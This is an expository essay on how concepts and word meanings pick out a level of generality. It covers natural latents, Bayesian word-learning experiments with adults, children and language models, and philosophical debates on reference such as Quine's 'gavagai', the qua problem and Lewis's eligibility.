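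Suppose the gases are two forms of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. Physicists would calculate no rise in entropy when the gases mix, and none of their experiments would contradict them. Later, someone invents a membrane that lets only one form through, and uses it to extract work from the mixing. This person needs to include a rise in entropy in the calculation. According to Jaynes, each calculation is correct for the variables that its user can control. The membrane also adds a natural latent, the proportion of each form, which is the same across well-mixed pockets of the gas and which nobody could measure before.

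Shalizi and Moore reject the view that entropy is purely subjective because, they say, it would imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it. This is a good objection to that view, but it has less force against Jaynes's point about the argon, where the two physicists agree about what the molecules do and differ only in which variables they can use. Shalizi and Moore accept that observers can differ in this way, since in their method the observer chooses what to measure and the dynamics determine the rest.

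Critics of the idea that all capable minds will converge on the same concepts go further. They argue that even the textbook example of reducing one theory to another, explaining thermodynamics by the motion of molecules, depends on more than the laws of motion. Someone has to choose which microstates to group together, and different observers could choose differently. The laws also work equally well backwards in time, so explaining why entropy rises requires the further assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. Finally, observers collect data only through instruments that work at particular scales.

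The low-entropy beginning doesn't support this argument, because it is a fact about the universe and not an observer's decision. The choice of what to lump together supports it better, but the dynamics leave few stable options. An observer can check on the sheep at any interval from a minute to a year, but for most purposes there are only three answers: its exact position, its field, or nothing. Any interval from five minutes to two hours gives the field. The range is far wider for a gas, since a molecule of air collides billions of times a second and a tank may take hours to cool. Jansma and Hoel's five groupings out of 52 also support this reply, if one accepts their score.

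The reply is weakest for systems like the critical magnet, where no gap separates one scale from the next. Even where the gap is wide, people don't always mean the longest-lasting level. When a farmer says that the sheep has been in the same place for the past hour, "place" naturally means the field. But the farmer can also say that the sheep is by the hedge, which is out of date within minutes. A rule that always chose the longest-lasting level would misinterpret that remark.

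## Can a few examples show which level a word names?

A listener has to work out from how people use a word such as the farmer's "place" which level it names, and usually has only a few examples.

People usually grasp roughly what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. Wentworth and Lorell show how few that is by counting the word's possible meanings. A one-megabyte picture contains about 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures. In principle, "dog" could apply to any set of them, which gives $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible meanings, and picking out an arbitrary one would take a label for nearly every picture. People must therefore have narrowed the possibilities to a short list before they heard the word, by noticing patterns in the world. Wentworth and Lorell think the list consists of natural latents.

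If someone other than the speaker picks the pictures, each yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information about what the word means, so five labels can single out the meaning only if there are at most 32 equally likely candidates. A speaker who chooses what to point at can convey more, because the choice is also evidence.

A short list can still contain several levels. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian called Max and says "fep". "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" can all be on the listener's list, since breeds and broader kinds can each have their own latent. Max belongs to all three categories. So does every other Dalmatian, and no number of Dalmatians will ever rule out "dog". (Philosophers ask what makes a word mean one of these and not another, whereas the question here is how a listener could find out.)

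### The size principle

Examples can count against a meaning without ruling it out. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be an odd coincidence for the first three feps to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, turn this intuition into a formula, based on Tenenbaum's earlier work on concept learning. Suppose a speaker draws examples at random from the things that the word names. In a category of size $s$, each member has a chance of $1/s$ of being drawn, so the likelihood of $n$ particular examples is

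$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{category}) = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^n$$

if they all belong to the category, and zero if any of them doesn't. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Take a small world with 1,000 animals, of which 100 are dogs and 10 of those are Dalmatians. Before seeing any examples, a learner gives "dog" a probability of 90 per cent and the other two meanings 5 per cent each, since people generally expect a new word to be at the middle level. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives:

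| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 5% | 35.6% | 98.2% |
| Dog | 100 | 90% | 64.1% | 1.8% |
| Animal | 1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | below 0.001% |

One Dalmatian favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by only 10 to 1, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 18 to 1 for "dog". Three Dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1. The chance that a Labrador is also a fep is the total probability of the meanings that include Labradors. It falls from 64 per cent after one Dalmatian to 2 per cent after three. If the three examples are a Dalmatian, a terrier and a poodle, "Dalmatian" is impossible and "dog" rises above 99.9 per cent.

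The result depends heavily on the prior. With equal priors, a single Dalmatian would already give the meaning "Dalmatian" a probability of 90 per cent. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if the learner gave equal weight to every possible set of animals, the best-scoring meaning would always be the set containing only the examples, so "fep" would just mean Max. The size principle therefore needs a list of candidate meanings to choose from, like the one in Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

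### What adults and children do

Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet that spoke a foreign language find the objects it wanted. In each trial, the students saw one or three photographs of things with a new name, then picked out everything else with that name from a set of 24. If they had seen a Dalmatian, for example, the set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, and the rest were vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used green peppers and yellow trucks in the same way. Two groups of 36 children aged three and four did similar tasks with toys.

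The table shows how often participants extended the word to the middle level, such as from Dalmatians to other dogs.

| Participants | After one example | After three of the same narrow kind | After three different dogs, peppers or trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| Children, first group | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| Children, second group | 40% | 6% | 75% |

Adults nearly always included the other Dalmatians. They included other animals 9 per cent of the time when given one Dalmatian as an example, 1 per cent when given three Dalmatians, and 87 per cent when given three different animals.

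These results count against two simpler rules. A learner who always chose the smallest category containing the examples would settle on "Dalmatian" after one example, which most adults didn't do. A learner who only ruled out meanings that didn't fit the examples would treat three Dalmatians exactly like one. Repetition of the word doesn't explain the results either. The experimenter named a single toy three times for the second group of children, so they heard the word as often as the children who saw three toys, but they still extended it more broadly.

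The predictions of a model based on the size principle had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' average choices. This rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum gave middle-level categories ten times their usual prior weight. For the second group of children, the correlation was 0.91 without the extra weight and 0.89 with it, so the adults' strong preference for the middle level may come from experience with words.

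The model's categories and their sizes came from the same adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. The fit therefore shows how people choose among human categories, but it doesn't show that a listener who divided animals up differently would arrive at the same level.

### Showing the examples one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that the narrowing came from comparison rather than a sense of coincidence. Someone who sees three Dalmatians side by side notices the details they share. In ordinary life, people usually come across examples one at a time, so Spencer and colleagues ran the task with examples shown side by side and with examples shown one at a time. They tested 58 adults in three main experiments and further adults in two supplementary ones.

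| How the examples appeared | Which trials came first | Extended after one example | Extended after several of the same narrow kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three together | Either | 48% | 11% |
| Three, one at a time | Several examples | 31% | 53% |
| Six, one at a time | Several examples | 40% | 52% |
| Three together (first supplement) | Several examples | 25% | 17% |
| Three together (second supplement) | Several examples | 16% | 11% |

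When the examples appeared one at a time, the narrowing disappeared or reversed. Six examples didn't narrow the meaning at all, though they should have narrowed it more than three did.

But in both experiments with one-at-a-time displays, the trials with several examples also came first. Spencer and colleagues ran the supplementary experiments to check that this order made no difference. They concluded that it didn't, but it seems to have made one, because the narrowing shrank from 38 points to 8 and 4 even though the examples appeared together.

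In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) separated the two factors in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. The table gives the size of the narrowing in standard deviations, where a negative number means a reversal.

| How the three examples appeared | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

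The order of the trials made a large difference. Showing the examples one at a time made little difference on its own, but it contributed to the reversal when the three-example trials came first. Lewis and Frank replicated both earlier results and rejected Spencer and colleagues' explanation.

Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three Dalmatians treat the single Dalmatian in a later trial as a fourth example, and so interpret the new word narrowly too. But the same thing happened when the later trial used a different word, which should have signalled a different meaning. They reply that participants may not have paid much attention to the words, since nobody tested them on their meanings. They call their explanation of the reversal highly speculative.

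The narrowing is therefore a solid result when the single example comes first, but the mental process behind it is less clear. *Learning words in space and time*, a follow-up to the 2011 experiments, presents a neural model of word learning that reproduces both the narrowing and its reversal. If Lewis and Frank are right about the fourth Dalmatian, two listeners can see the same example and choose different levels because only one of them has earlier examples to remember.

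### Tests with image models and language models

People may decide how far to extend a word partly by how much new things look like the examples. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data, using eight trained image models to measure how far each test picture was from the average of the examples. On all eight measures, people were less likely to extend a word to more distant pictures. They extended it to other animals only 1.1 per cent of the time after seeing three Dalmatians, but 77.5 per cent of the time after seeing three different animals, a jump of 76 points. The single distance cutoff that best reproduced this jump gave one of 67 points, which falls short by only about one picture in 12. Similarity therefore accounts for more of the effect than the raw percentages suggest, though not for all of it.

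Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave language models a version of the task called the number game. A program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. After 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "even numbers", which has 50 members, or "powers of two", which has 7. By the size principle, the three examples favour powers of two by $(50/7)^3$, or about 364 to 1.

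Five models, including GPT-4o, the strongest, did not strongly favor the narrower rule when asked directly. They began to do so when the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of two, and GPT-4o's answers then matched people's almost perfectly. Separate tests showed no link between how well the models could identify these properties and how they answered without the list. The models seem to have had the relevant information but not used it as a source of candidate meanings until the prompt listed the properties.

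*CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people with AI models, reports a case with newer models. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers were odd. The people also seem to have considered "numbers in the teens and thirties". That category has only 20 members, so the size principle favours it over the odd numbers by about 16 to 1. The models' answer makes sense only if they started with a strong bias towards simple rules. *CogGym* chose this case because the disagreement was so sharp, so it doesn't show how often models and people disagree.

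Some models start with much the same preferences as people when naming ordinary objects. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) found that two open models that label pictures prefer middle-level names, as people do.

### When the assumptions fail

The size principle assumes that the speaker draws examples from the things the word names. Xu and Tenenbaum describe another experiment that varied only who chose the examples. In one condition, the experimenter named three very similar objects. In the other, she named one and offered the child a sticker for finding two more. The children chose the objects most like the first, and she confirmed that they were right. Both groups saw nearly the same three examples, but children narrowed the meaning only when the experimenter had chosen all three. Adults showed the same pattern. This inference is correct,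 because a child who wants a sticker will make the safest choice whatever the word means.

In the small world of 1,000 animals, a learner who thinks that the choice of examples had nothing to do with the word's meaning still gives "dog" a probability of 90 per cent after any number of Dalmatians. If the speaker was choosing from the feps, and "fep" means "Dalmatian", this learner settles on too broad a level. A learner can also make the opposite mistake, by assuming that the speaker sampled from the whole category when the speaker had nothing else to point at. Someone who grew up among firs could come to think that "tree" means "fir" in this way.

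Even a slight suspicion of this kind greatly weakens the inference. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the speaker was in a kennel with only the ten Dalmatians, and would have pointed at them whatever "fep" meant. Three Dalmatians then favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by about 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. "Dog" remains more probable, at 62 per cent to 34. More Dalmatians don't help, because a speaker in that kennel would point only at Dalmatians, however many examples they gave.

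A helpful teacher of "dog" would probably show several breeds, so three Dalmatians from such a teacher are even stronger evidence for the narrow meaning than three Dalmatians drawn at random. But teachers may also choose typical cases. Someone who teaches "animal" with a dog, a horse and a cow has shown only mammals, and a learner who applies the size principle will settle on "mammal". So the learner has to know both that the teacher is trying to help and how the teacher chooses examples.

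Finally, the learner needs a measure of size. Xu and Tenenbaum used the average dissimilarity between a category's members, as judged by their participants, rather than the number of animals in it. This is plausible as psychology, but it depends on who is judging. Suppose that to someone who hardly notices differences between breeds, Dalmatians seem half as varied as dogs in general, rather than a tenth as varied. Three Dalmatians then favour the narrow meaning by only $2^3$, or 8 to 1, and "dog" stays ahead with a probability of about 69 per cent. A breeder and a newcomer can therefore see the same three Dalmatians, start with the same prior probabilities, reason correctly and still choose different levels.

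### Negative examples and contrasting words

A negative example avoids most of these problems. If the speaker points at a Labrador and says "not a fep", that rules out both "dog" and "animal", and the learner doesn't need to know how the speaker chose the Labrador or how many dogs there are. Positive examples can't rule out meanings that are too broad, only ones that are too narrow. A learner who wrongly guesses "Dalmatian" can therefore be corrected by one terrier called a "fep", but no positive example can correct a learner who guesses "animal".

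Learners can also choose the test cases themselves. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes a 1956 study in which students saw 81 pictures that varied in four ways. The students knew that one picture belonged to a category and could ask about others. Careful students changed one feature at a time to find out whether it mattered. Some changed two at once, which saved a question if the answer was yes but left them unsure which feature mattered if it was no. When categories are nested, the best case to ask about belongs to the broader category but not the narrower one. Two such questions are enough to identify the right level among up to four.

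Words that the learner already knows can also rule out meanings. If "dog" already has a name and no two words mean exactly the same thing, "fep" can't mean "dog". In the small world, that leaves "Dalmatian" and "animal" with equal priors, and seeing a single Dalmatian called "fep" raises the probability of "Dalmatian" to 99 per cent. This inference is wrong if "fep" means "animal", or if it's a foreign word for "dog". A stricter assumption, that each thing has only one name, would make it impossible to learn "Dalmatian" and "animal" as well as "dog".

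Contrasting cases also work for latents that aren't categories of objects. In the building with four sensors, "conditions in the building" could refer to the heating alone, the heating with either room's light, or the heating with both lights. If the speaker says that conditions haven't changed on a day when only the first room's light has changed, that rules out the two latents that include this light. Whether the speaker says the same on a day when only the second room's light has changed then decides between the remaining two. Similarly, somebody who says that a tank is at 20 °C "again" can't be naming its microstate, because the molecules haven't returned to their earlier positions.

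All of these methods need a case in which the candidates differ. Where the only trees are firs, pointing at examples can't show whether a word means "tree" or "fir", so a listener would have to ask what the speaker would call an acacia.

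## What makes a word refer to one kind and not to a broader or narrower one?

Asking a speaker what they would call an acacia helps only if something already makes their word mean "tree" rather than "fir", or the reverse. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about what fixes a word's meaning in this way, and Quine argued that nothing does so for words in general.

### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" in other scenes. People agree when they see a rabbit and disagree when they see an owl. But every scene with a rabbit also contains an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, so a second linguist who translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" would predict the same answers.

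The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes rules out "rabbit part" only if the word the linguist translates as "the same as" does mean that. If it means "part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits "rabbit part" too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test, while Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway thought that some odder translation would always pass it. Quine thought that the only facts about meaning are facts about how people are disposed to behave, so if these facts fit two translations equally well, neither is the right one.

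Quine's second argument is that when two whole theories predict all the same observations, a linguist could attribute either to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that physics has the same problem, yet nobody concludes from it that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that choosing a physical theory settles the physical facts but still leaves the choice between translations open.

Wentworth and Lorell start from this kind of difficulty, but cite evidence that minds converge in practice. They point out that children learn words quickly, and that engineers have had some success in grafting parts of one neural network onto another.

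A scene contains a rabbit exactly when it contains an undetached rabbit part, so the two variables are equivalent latents, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't distinguish between them. But nested kinds such as "rabbit" and "animal" aren't equivalent, because an owl is an animal but not a rabbit. Quine noted that, for this reason, a linguist has to ask about cases the speaker hasn't volunteered.

A speaker's answers therefore do much to determine the level, but they can't determine it alone. If a word referred to whatever its speaker was willing to apply it to, nobody could ever misapply a word. But some people would call a whale a fish, and they would be misapplying "fish".

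### The causal theory and the qua problem

On an older view, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Around 1970, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam objected that speakers often know too little to describe a kind uniquely, and that much of what they believe about it may be false. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) sets out the causal theory that many philosophers adopted instead. On this theory, somebody introduces the word "tiger" in the presence of a tiger, and later encounters with tigers probably help fix what the word refers to. Everyone else borrows the reference from earlier speakers. Their word refers to tigers because of this causal chain, even if nothing fits their idea of a tiger.

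The first animal named "tiger" was also a cat and a mammal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who favoured a causal theory of reference, called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Something must determine that the speaker named the animal as a tiger and not as a mammal. Seeing more tigers can't rule out "mammal", just as seeing more Dalmatians can't rule out "dog".

In 2023, Max Deutsch argued that the problem is an illusion, because a word refers to the property that caused the naming. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the cause is the heat, not the acidity. Similarly, when Adam meets a strange creature in the forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud.

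Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that too many properties pass this test. A natural way to decide whether a property mattered is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. The beaker wouldn't have broken if the glass had been much thicker, so the thickness mattered as well as the heat. A beaker's breaking can depend on several properties, but a word needs a single referent. Adam wouldn't have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, yet neither its size nor its location is part of what "elephant" means. And if he had planned to name the next animal he met, whatever it was, he would have spoken even if it hadn't been an elephant, so being an elephant would fail the test.

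Broader kinds are especially hard to exclude in this way. If Adam would have kept quiet on meeting a rhinoceros, he would presumably also have kept quiet on meeting a lizard or a rock. So "elephant", "mammal" and "animal" all count as relevant.

### What the speaker had in mind

Devitt and Sterelny's solution was to add a small description to the causal theory. Adam intends to name a species of animal, and his contact with the elephant determines which one. Because he intends to name a species, and the elephant belongs to only one, his word doesn't refer to mammals or animals in general. He needn't know anything else about elephants.

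The solution works for nested kinds only if the intention specifies a level. Intending to name "a kind of animal" is not enough, because mammals are a kind of animal too. In the earlier example of dogs, someone who wants a word for what all dogs share, whatever their breed, does specify a level. This has the same effect as making each breed a block.

Papic describes two problems with adding descriptions to a causal theory of reference. First, descriptions bring back the problem of error. It seems possible to name the platypus while wrongly believing that it is a bird, but someone who intended to name "this species of bird" would, on a strict reading, have named nothing. Second, the theory no longer explains reference by causes alone. Adam's thought has to be about species, not genera or families. If a further intention makes it so, the same question arises about that intention. If causal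 contact makes it so, the qua problem returns, because any example of a species is also an example of a group of living things.

### Eligibility

David Lewis's theory starts with whole sentences and looks for the best overall assignment of references to their words, instead of linking words to things one at a time. In one version, the sentences are all the platitudes that people accept without question, and the assignment has to make them true.

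Putnam had popularised an argument that this leaves reference wide open. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, illustrates it by letting "Billy" refer to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refer to Billy. To compensate, "runs" now applies to the Taj Mahal exactly when Billy runs, and every other predicate changes in the same way. In general, let $\varphi$ be any rearrangement of the objects in the world. If a name used to refer to $a$, it now refers to $\varphi(a)$, and each predicate $P$ becomes $P'$, which applies to an object when $P$ applied to the object that $\varphi$ moved there. Then

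$$P'(\varphi(a)) = P(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(a))) = P(a),$$

so every simple sentence is true or false exactly as before, and one can extend the proof to all the others.

Lewis replied that a good theory must fit the data and also be simple, and that its simplicity depends on which properties it mentions. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, and the longer another property's shortest definition in physical terms, the less natural it is. On this view, cats, pencils and puddles are moderately natural. Other things being equal, a more natural candidate is more eligible to be what a word refers to. Philosophers also call this idea reference magnetism. The rearranged version of "runs" needs the ordinary definition plus a description of the rearrangement, so it is less eligible. Scholars dispute how far Lewis accepted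 this theory. *Lewis on magnetism* argues that it was never his considered view.

Eligibility works well for excluding contrived candidates, such as "tiger if seen before 2050, and otherwise lion", but it helps much less with nested kinds, because tigers, cats and mammals are all reasonable categories. If we define a tiger as a mammal with certain further features, "mammal" has the shorter definition, so eligibility would favour the broadest category that fits usage. In the building with four sensors, it would rank the heating alone above the heating together with a light, but it wouldn't rank either room's light above the other's.

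The rule may even favour the wrong level for the tank of gas. The positions and velocities of molecules are close to the terms of fundamental physics, while defining temperature also requires averaging over the molecules. The microstate would therefore be the more eligible referent for "temperature" if people's use of the word didn't exclude it.

Williams has a more basic objection to the version that starts from platitudes. Suppose a community's platitudes could all be true in a world containing some finite number of things, $n$. By a theorem of Leon Henkin, any consistent set of sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and its objects can be anything, such as the numbers below $n$. One could write out this interpretation as a very long list saying which numbers count as "tigers", which as "tables", and so on. Call the length of the list $m$.

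Some possible worlds look exactly like ours, but their quarks consist of smaller particles, which may consist of smaller ones still, and so on. Each extra layer lengthens the physical definitions of "tiger" and "table", but the list of numbers still has length $m$. In a world with enough layers, the numbers are more eligible than the animals, so "tiger" refers to numbers, although its speakers behave just as we do. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and points out that nobody knows that ours isn't one of them. He concludes that Lewis's remedy threatens to be "worse than the disease".

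Williams did not extend the argument to Lewis's other main version, which starts from conventions about when to utter a sentence. But in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015), Williams still finds implausible commitments in how Lewis used naturalness, and considers alternatives.

### Eligibility and natural latents

Williams suggests that a defender of eligibility could answer the Pythagorean worlds objection by finding another objective way to distinguish interesting large-scale properties from contrived ones. This method could not appeal to what people mean, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning.

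The natural latent conditions may determine which kind a word refers to. Temperature is a natural latent over distant pockets of gas because the pockets' states are independent given the temperature, and each pocket's state reveals it. If molecules turned out to have ten more layers of structure, temperature would qualify just as easily, as long as those two conditions still held. An arbitrary set of molecular states would still fail, because the state of one pocket wouldn't reveal whether the state of another was in the set.

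However, neither approach explains why a word refers to dogs in general rather than only to poodles. Both kinds are fairly natural in Lewis's sense, and each can be a natural latent over a suitable division. Lewis's measure ranks them, but by a standard that seems to have little to do with what people mean. The natural latent conditions don't rank them, because they apply to each latent only relative to its own division. If the speaker's meaning determines the division, the theory uses meaning to explain meaning, which Williams wanted to avoid.

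### Causes at the right level

A third approach is to look for the kind that has the right causal role. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts the example Stephen Yablo used to introduce the relevant idea in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others, and she pecks at a scarlet one. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

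In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo says that one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. "Coloured" doesn't screen off red, because she wouldn't have pecked at a blue target. A cause is proportional to its effect if it screens off everything more specific and nothing less specific screens it off. Red is the only one of the three that meets both conditions.

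This principle is closely related to natural latents. Suppose Sophie sees scarlet, crimson, blue and green targets equally often. Let one block be the target's exact shade and the other be whether she pecks.

| Candidate latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured or not | 0 | 1 |
| Red or not | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Exact shade | 1 | 0 |

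All four targets are coloured, so "coloured or not" is constant and explains nothing about Sophie's pecking. The exact shade explains her pecking fully, but nobody could work out the shade from a peck. "Red or not" explains her pecking and can be worked out from it, so it is an exact natural latent. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, the same four targets would make "scarlet or not" the natural latent instead. The level therefore depends on which effect one puts in the second block.

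Proportionality could repair Deutsch's answer to the qua problem. If a speaker says "elephant" of elephants but not of rhinoceroses, then being an elephant is a proportional cause of the speaker's saying it, and being a mammal isn't.

The rule still has two difficulties. At the original naming, Adam might have given the same name to any large, strange animal he met. The proportional cause would then be "large, strange animal", even though he meant to name a species. Later uses raise the problem of error again. If somebody calls both leopards and jaguars "leopards", the proportional cause is what the two cats have in common, so the rule implies that this person refers to both and makes no mistake.

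Philosophers also disagree about whether causes have to be proportional. *Proportionality* distinguishes Yablo's modest claim, that "red" is the better answer, from his stronger claim, that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. Many people would find the stronger claim hard to accept, and a strict requirement of proportionality would make many ordinary causal statements false, because few of them mention exactly the right amount of detail. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* calls the requirement "a bug" in theories that use it to defend the causal role of mental states.

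Touborg proposes applying the requirement only within a chosen domain of events. If the domain includes the target's being scarlet but not its being red, the statement about scarlet can be true. This preserves ordinary causal talk, but it also makes the level depend on which events are in the domain, much as a natural latent depends on the division.

### When nothing settles the level

The people who have seen only firs call them "trees". If their usage, their intentions, the naturalness of the candidates and the causes of their speech all fit "fir" and "tree in general" equally well, then the word's reference is indeterminate between the two. This differs from a listener's uncertainty about which one they mean, because the speakers have no further information to give. If someone asks them about acacias, they can only decide whether to call those "trees" too.

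Most of what they say is still clearly true or false. If there is a fir by the gate, "there is a tree by the gate" is true on either reading. The indeterminacy affects only sentences whose truth depends on the reading:

| Sentence | If "tree" means firs | If "tree" means trees in general |
|---|---|---|
| There is a tree by the gate | True | True |
| All trees have needles | True | False |
| An acacia is a tree | False | True |

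Williams allows that some indeterminacy may do no harm. For example, one can exchange $i$ and $-i$ throughout the mathematics of complex numbers, and every theorem remains true. Swapping rabbits for rabbit parts is similar if one adjusts the rest of the language to match. But swapping firs for trees in general, while leaving the other words as they are, changes which sentences are true.

The difference can matter even to speakers who never see an acacia. "All trees have needles" is a claim about the whole world, and its truth depends on whether "tree" has the broader or the narrower meaning. If these speakers ask friends abroad to plant trees along a road, the friends might plant elms, and the word's meaning would not settle whether they had done as asked.

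A common objection to Quine, made by John Searle among others, is that people know what they mean. The objection is strong when the choice is between rabbits and rabbit parts, because hardly anyone would accept that there is no fact about whether they have been talking about rabbits or ears. It is weaker when the choice is between a broader and a narrower kind. Somebody who has never thought about acacias can readily accept that nothing they have said or intended so far determines whether their word "tree" covers acacias.

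## Do the purposes of the person using the concept decide the level?

The friends abroad asked to plant trees along a road can ask what the trees are for. Elms will do for summer shade, but a winter windbreak needs firs or similar trees. A purpose can therefore settle a question that past usage leaves open. Some critics of Wentworth argue that purposes also determine which summaries of a system count as natural.

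### One molecule in the tank

In a published conversation with Wentworth in 2024, a critic imagined someone who cares only about the position of one molecule in a gas. Grouping the gas's microstates by pressure is almost unrelated to grouping them by that molecule's position, so knowing the pressure does not help locate the molecule. Pressure therefore seems a useful summary only for people who care about the kinds of things it affects.

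Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature are still the right summary for this person, as long as the task is to predict the later position from earlier measurements of limited precision. Chaos makes all the other measurements useless. The definition of mediation supports him. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the earlier measurements $X_1$ and the later state $X_2$, and $Y$ is any quantity that one can compute from $X_2$, then

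$$I(X_1; Y \mid \Lambda) = 0.$$

Once $\Lambda$ is known, the earlier measurements add nothing about $Y$, whatever $Y$ is.

However, a summary can be sufficient and still contain far more than someone needs. In a tank of known size, a gas molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere, so a person who wants only its position can ignore the pressure and temperature. A person who wants its speed needs the temperature but not the pressure. Wentworth accepts this at least in the extreme case where someone cares only about the tenth binary digit of the position. Nothing they can measure will help, so the best summary is empty.

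John Wentworth agreed that the summary depends on what an observer can measure, which is close to Jaynes's view of macrostates. In his account, the observations determine what there is to summarize, and the observer can only choose to discard more information. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) adds that for a gas it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because chaos amplifies any uncertainty, however small. This is persuasive for gases, but a commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on what kind of mind has them, and no process like chaos obviously rules out the alternatives there.

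### Two players on one board

Another critic, also writing in 2024, described a game on a grid of 36 squares, each randomly black or white at the start. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of any square. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Player B scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle.

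With unlimited memory, either player could list the right colour for every square. If they had little memory, A would divide the board into top and bottom, and B would divide it into rim and middle. They see the same board and have the same abilities, so only their goals can explain why they divide it differently.

This is a good example of a purpose creating a category, but it doesn't show that the players would find different natural latents. The squares on the starting board are independent, so the natural latent over any division of the board is a constant, and the categories "top half" and "rim" come entirely from the scoring.

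One reply was that if both players share a board, each needs the other's categories to predict the other's moves. The categories can then also help describe a natural latent. Suppose somebody looks at finished boards without knowing who played on each. Either the left or the right half of a board is enough to identify the player, and the player's identity determines the colour of every square. The player's identity is therefore a natural latent over the two halves, and its effect on the board is simplest to describe in terms of top, bottom, rim and middle.

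The same reasoning applies to a harder case from the debate, the concept "kosher animal", which a commenter doubted anyone except a religious Jew would naturally form. Someone who studied only animals probably wouldn't form it, but someone who studied what observant households buy could learn the rule from one group and use it to predict what another group will buy. A shared purpose can therefore produce a natural latent over people's behaviour, even if the concept isn't a natural latent over the animals themselves.

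Wentworth replies to the critics that there is a common set of natural concepts, and that agents with limited abilities or interests use only part of it. Agents with similar senses and goals use similar parts. A very capable agent would use nearly all of it when needed, because the alternatives, such as simulating every particle, take far too much computing or data. He adds that some agents learn what they need only late. A player who learns the winning conditions near the end of a game should collect information and general-purpose tools beforehand. People can also extend their senses, for example by building a thermal camera.

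These arguments give some reason to expect a shared stock of concepts among agents who can make the same measurements. They don't show that two agents will choose the same ones from it, and Wentworth doesn't claim this for agents with narrow interests. Honeybees have one dance for flowers within about 10 metres and another for flowers more than 40 metres away. People learned what the dances mean only after years of study, and hardly anyone uses the distinction. So even if everybody could learn every concept in the stock, a listener would still have to find out which one a speaker was using.

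### Favouring widespread latents

A listener who knows nothing about a speaker's purposes may still do better than guessing. In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a short argument for the theory, a critic says that real agents end up with a "fractal of latents" and that anyone trying to communicate should ignore nearly all of them. Natural latents don't indicate which ones to keep.

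Wentworth suggests giving more weight to latents that are natural over a larger region of space and time. What all cats have in common is relevant wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is relevant only near that cat. This weighting is a starting assumption, and someone who often meets a particular cat has reason to depart from it.

The critic replied that cats matter little unless you are a mouse. A mouse has to avoid the cat at every meeting, including the first four, and has to find cheese without being distracted by dust.

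Suppose the mouse lives in a barn with one cat, Tib. One latent contains what all cats share. A finer one also contains facts about Tib, such as that she sleeps in the loft until dusk. The general latent applies to far more cats, but Tib is the only cat the mouse ever meets, so both latents apply to every meeting in its life, and the finer one is more useful at each. The general latent has the advantage only before the first meeting, when the mouse can't know anything about Tib in particular and must already know something about cats in general if it is to survive.

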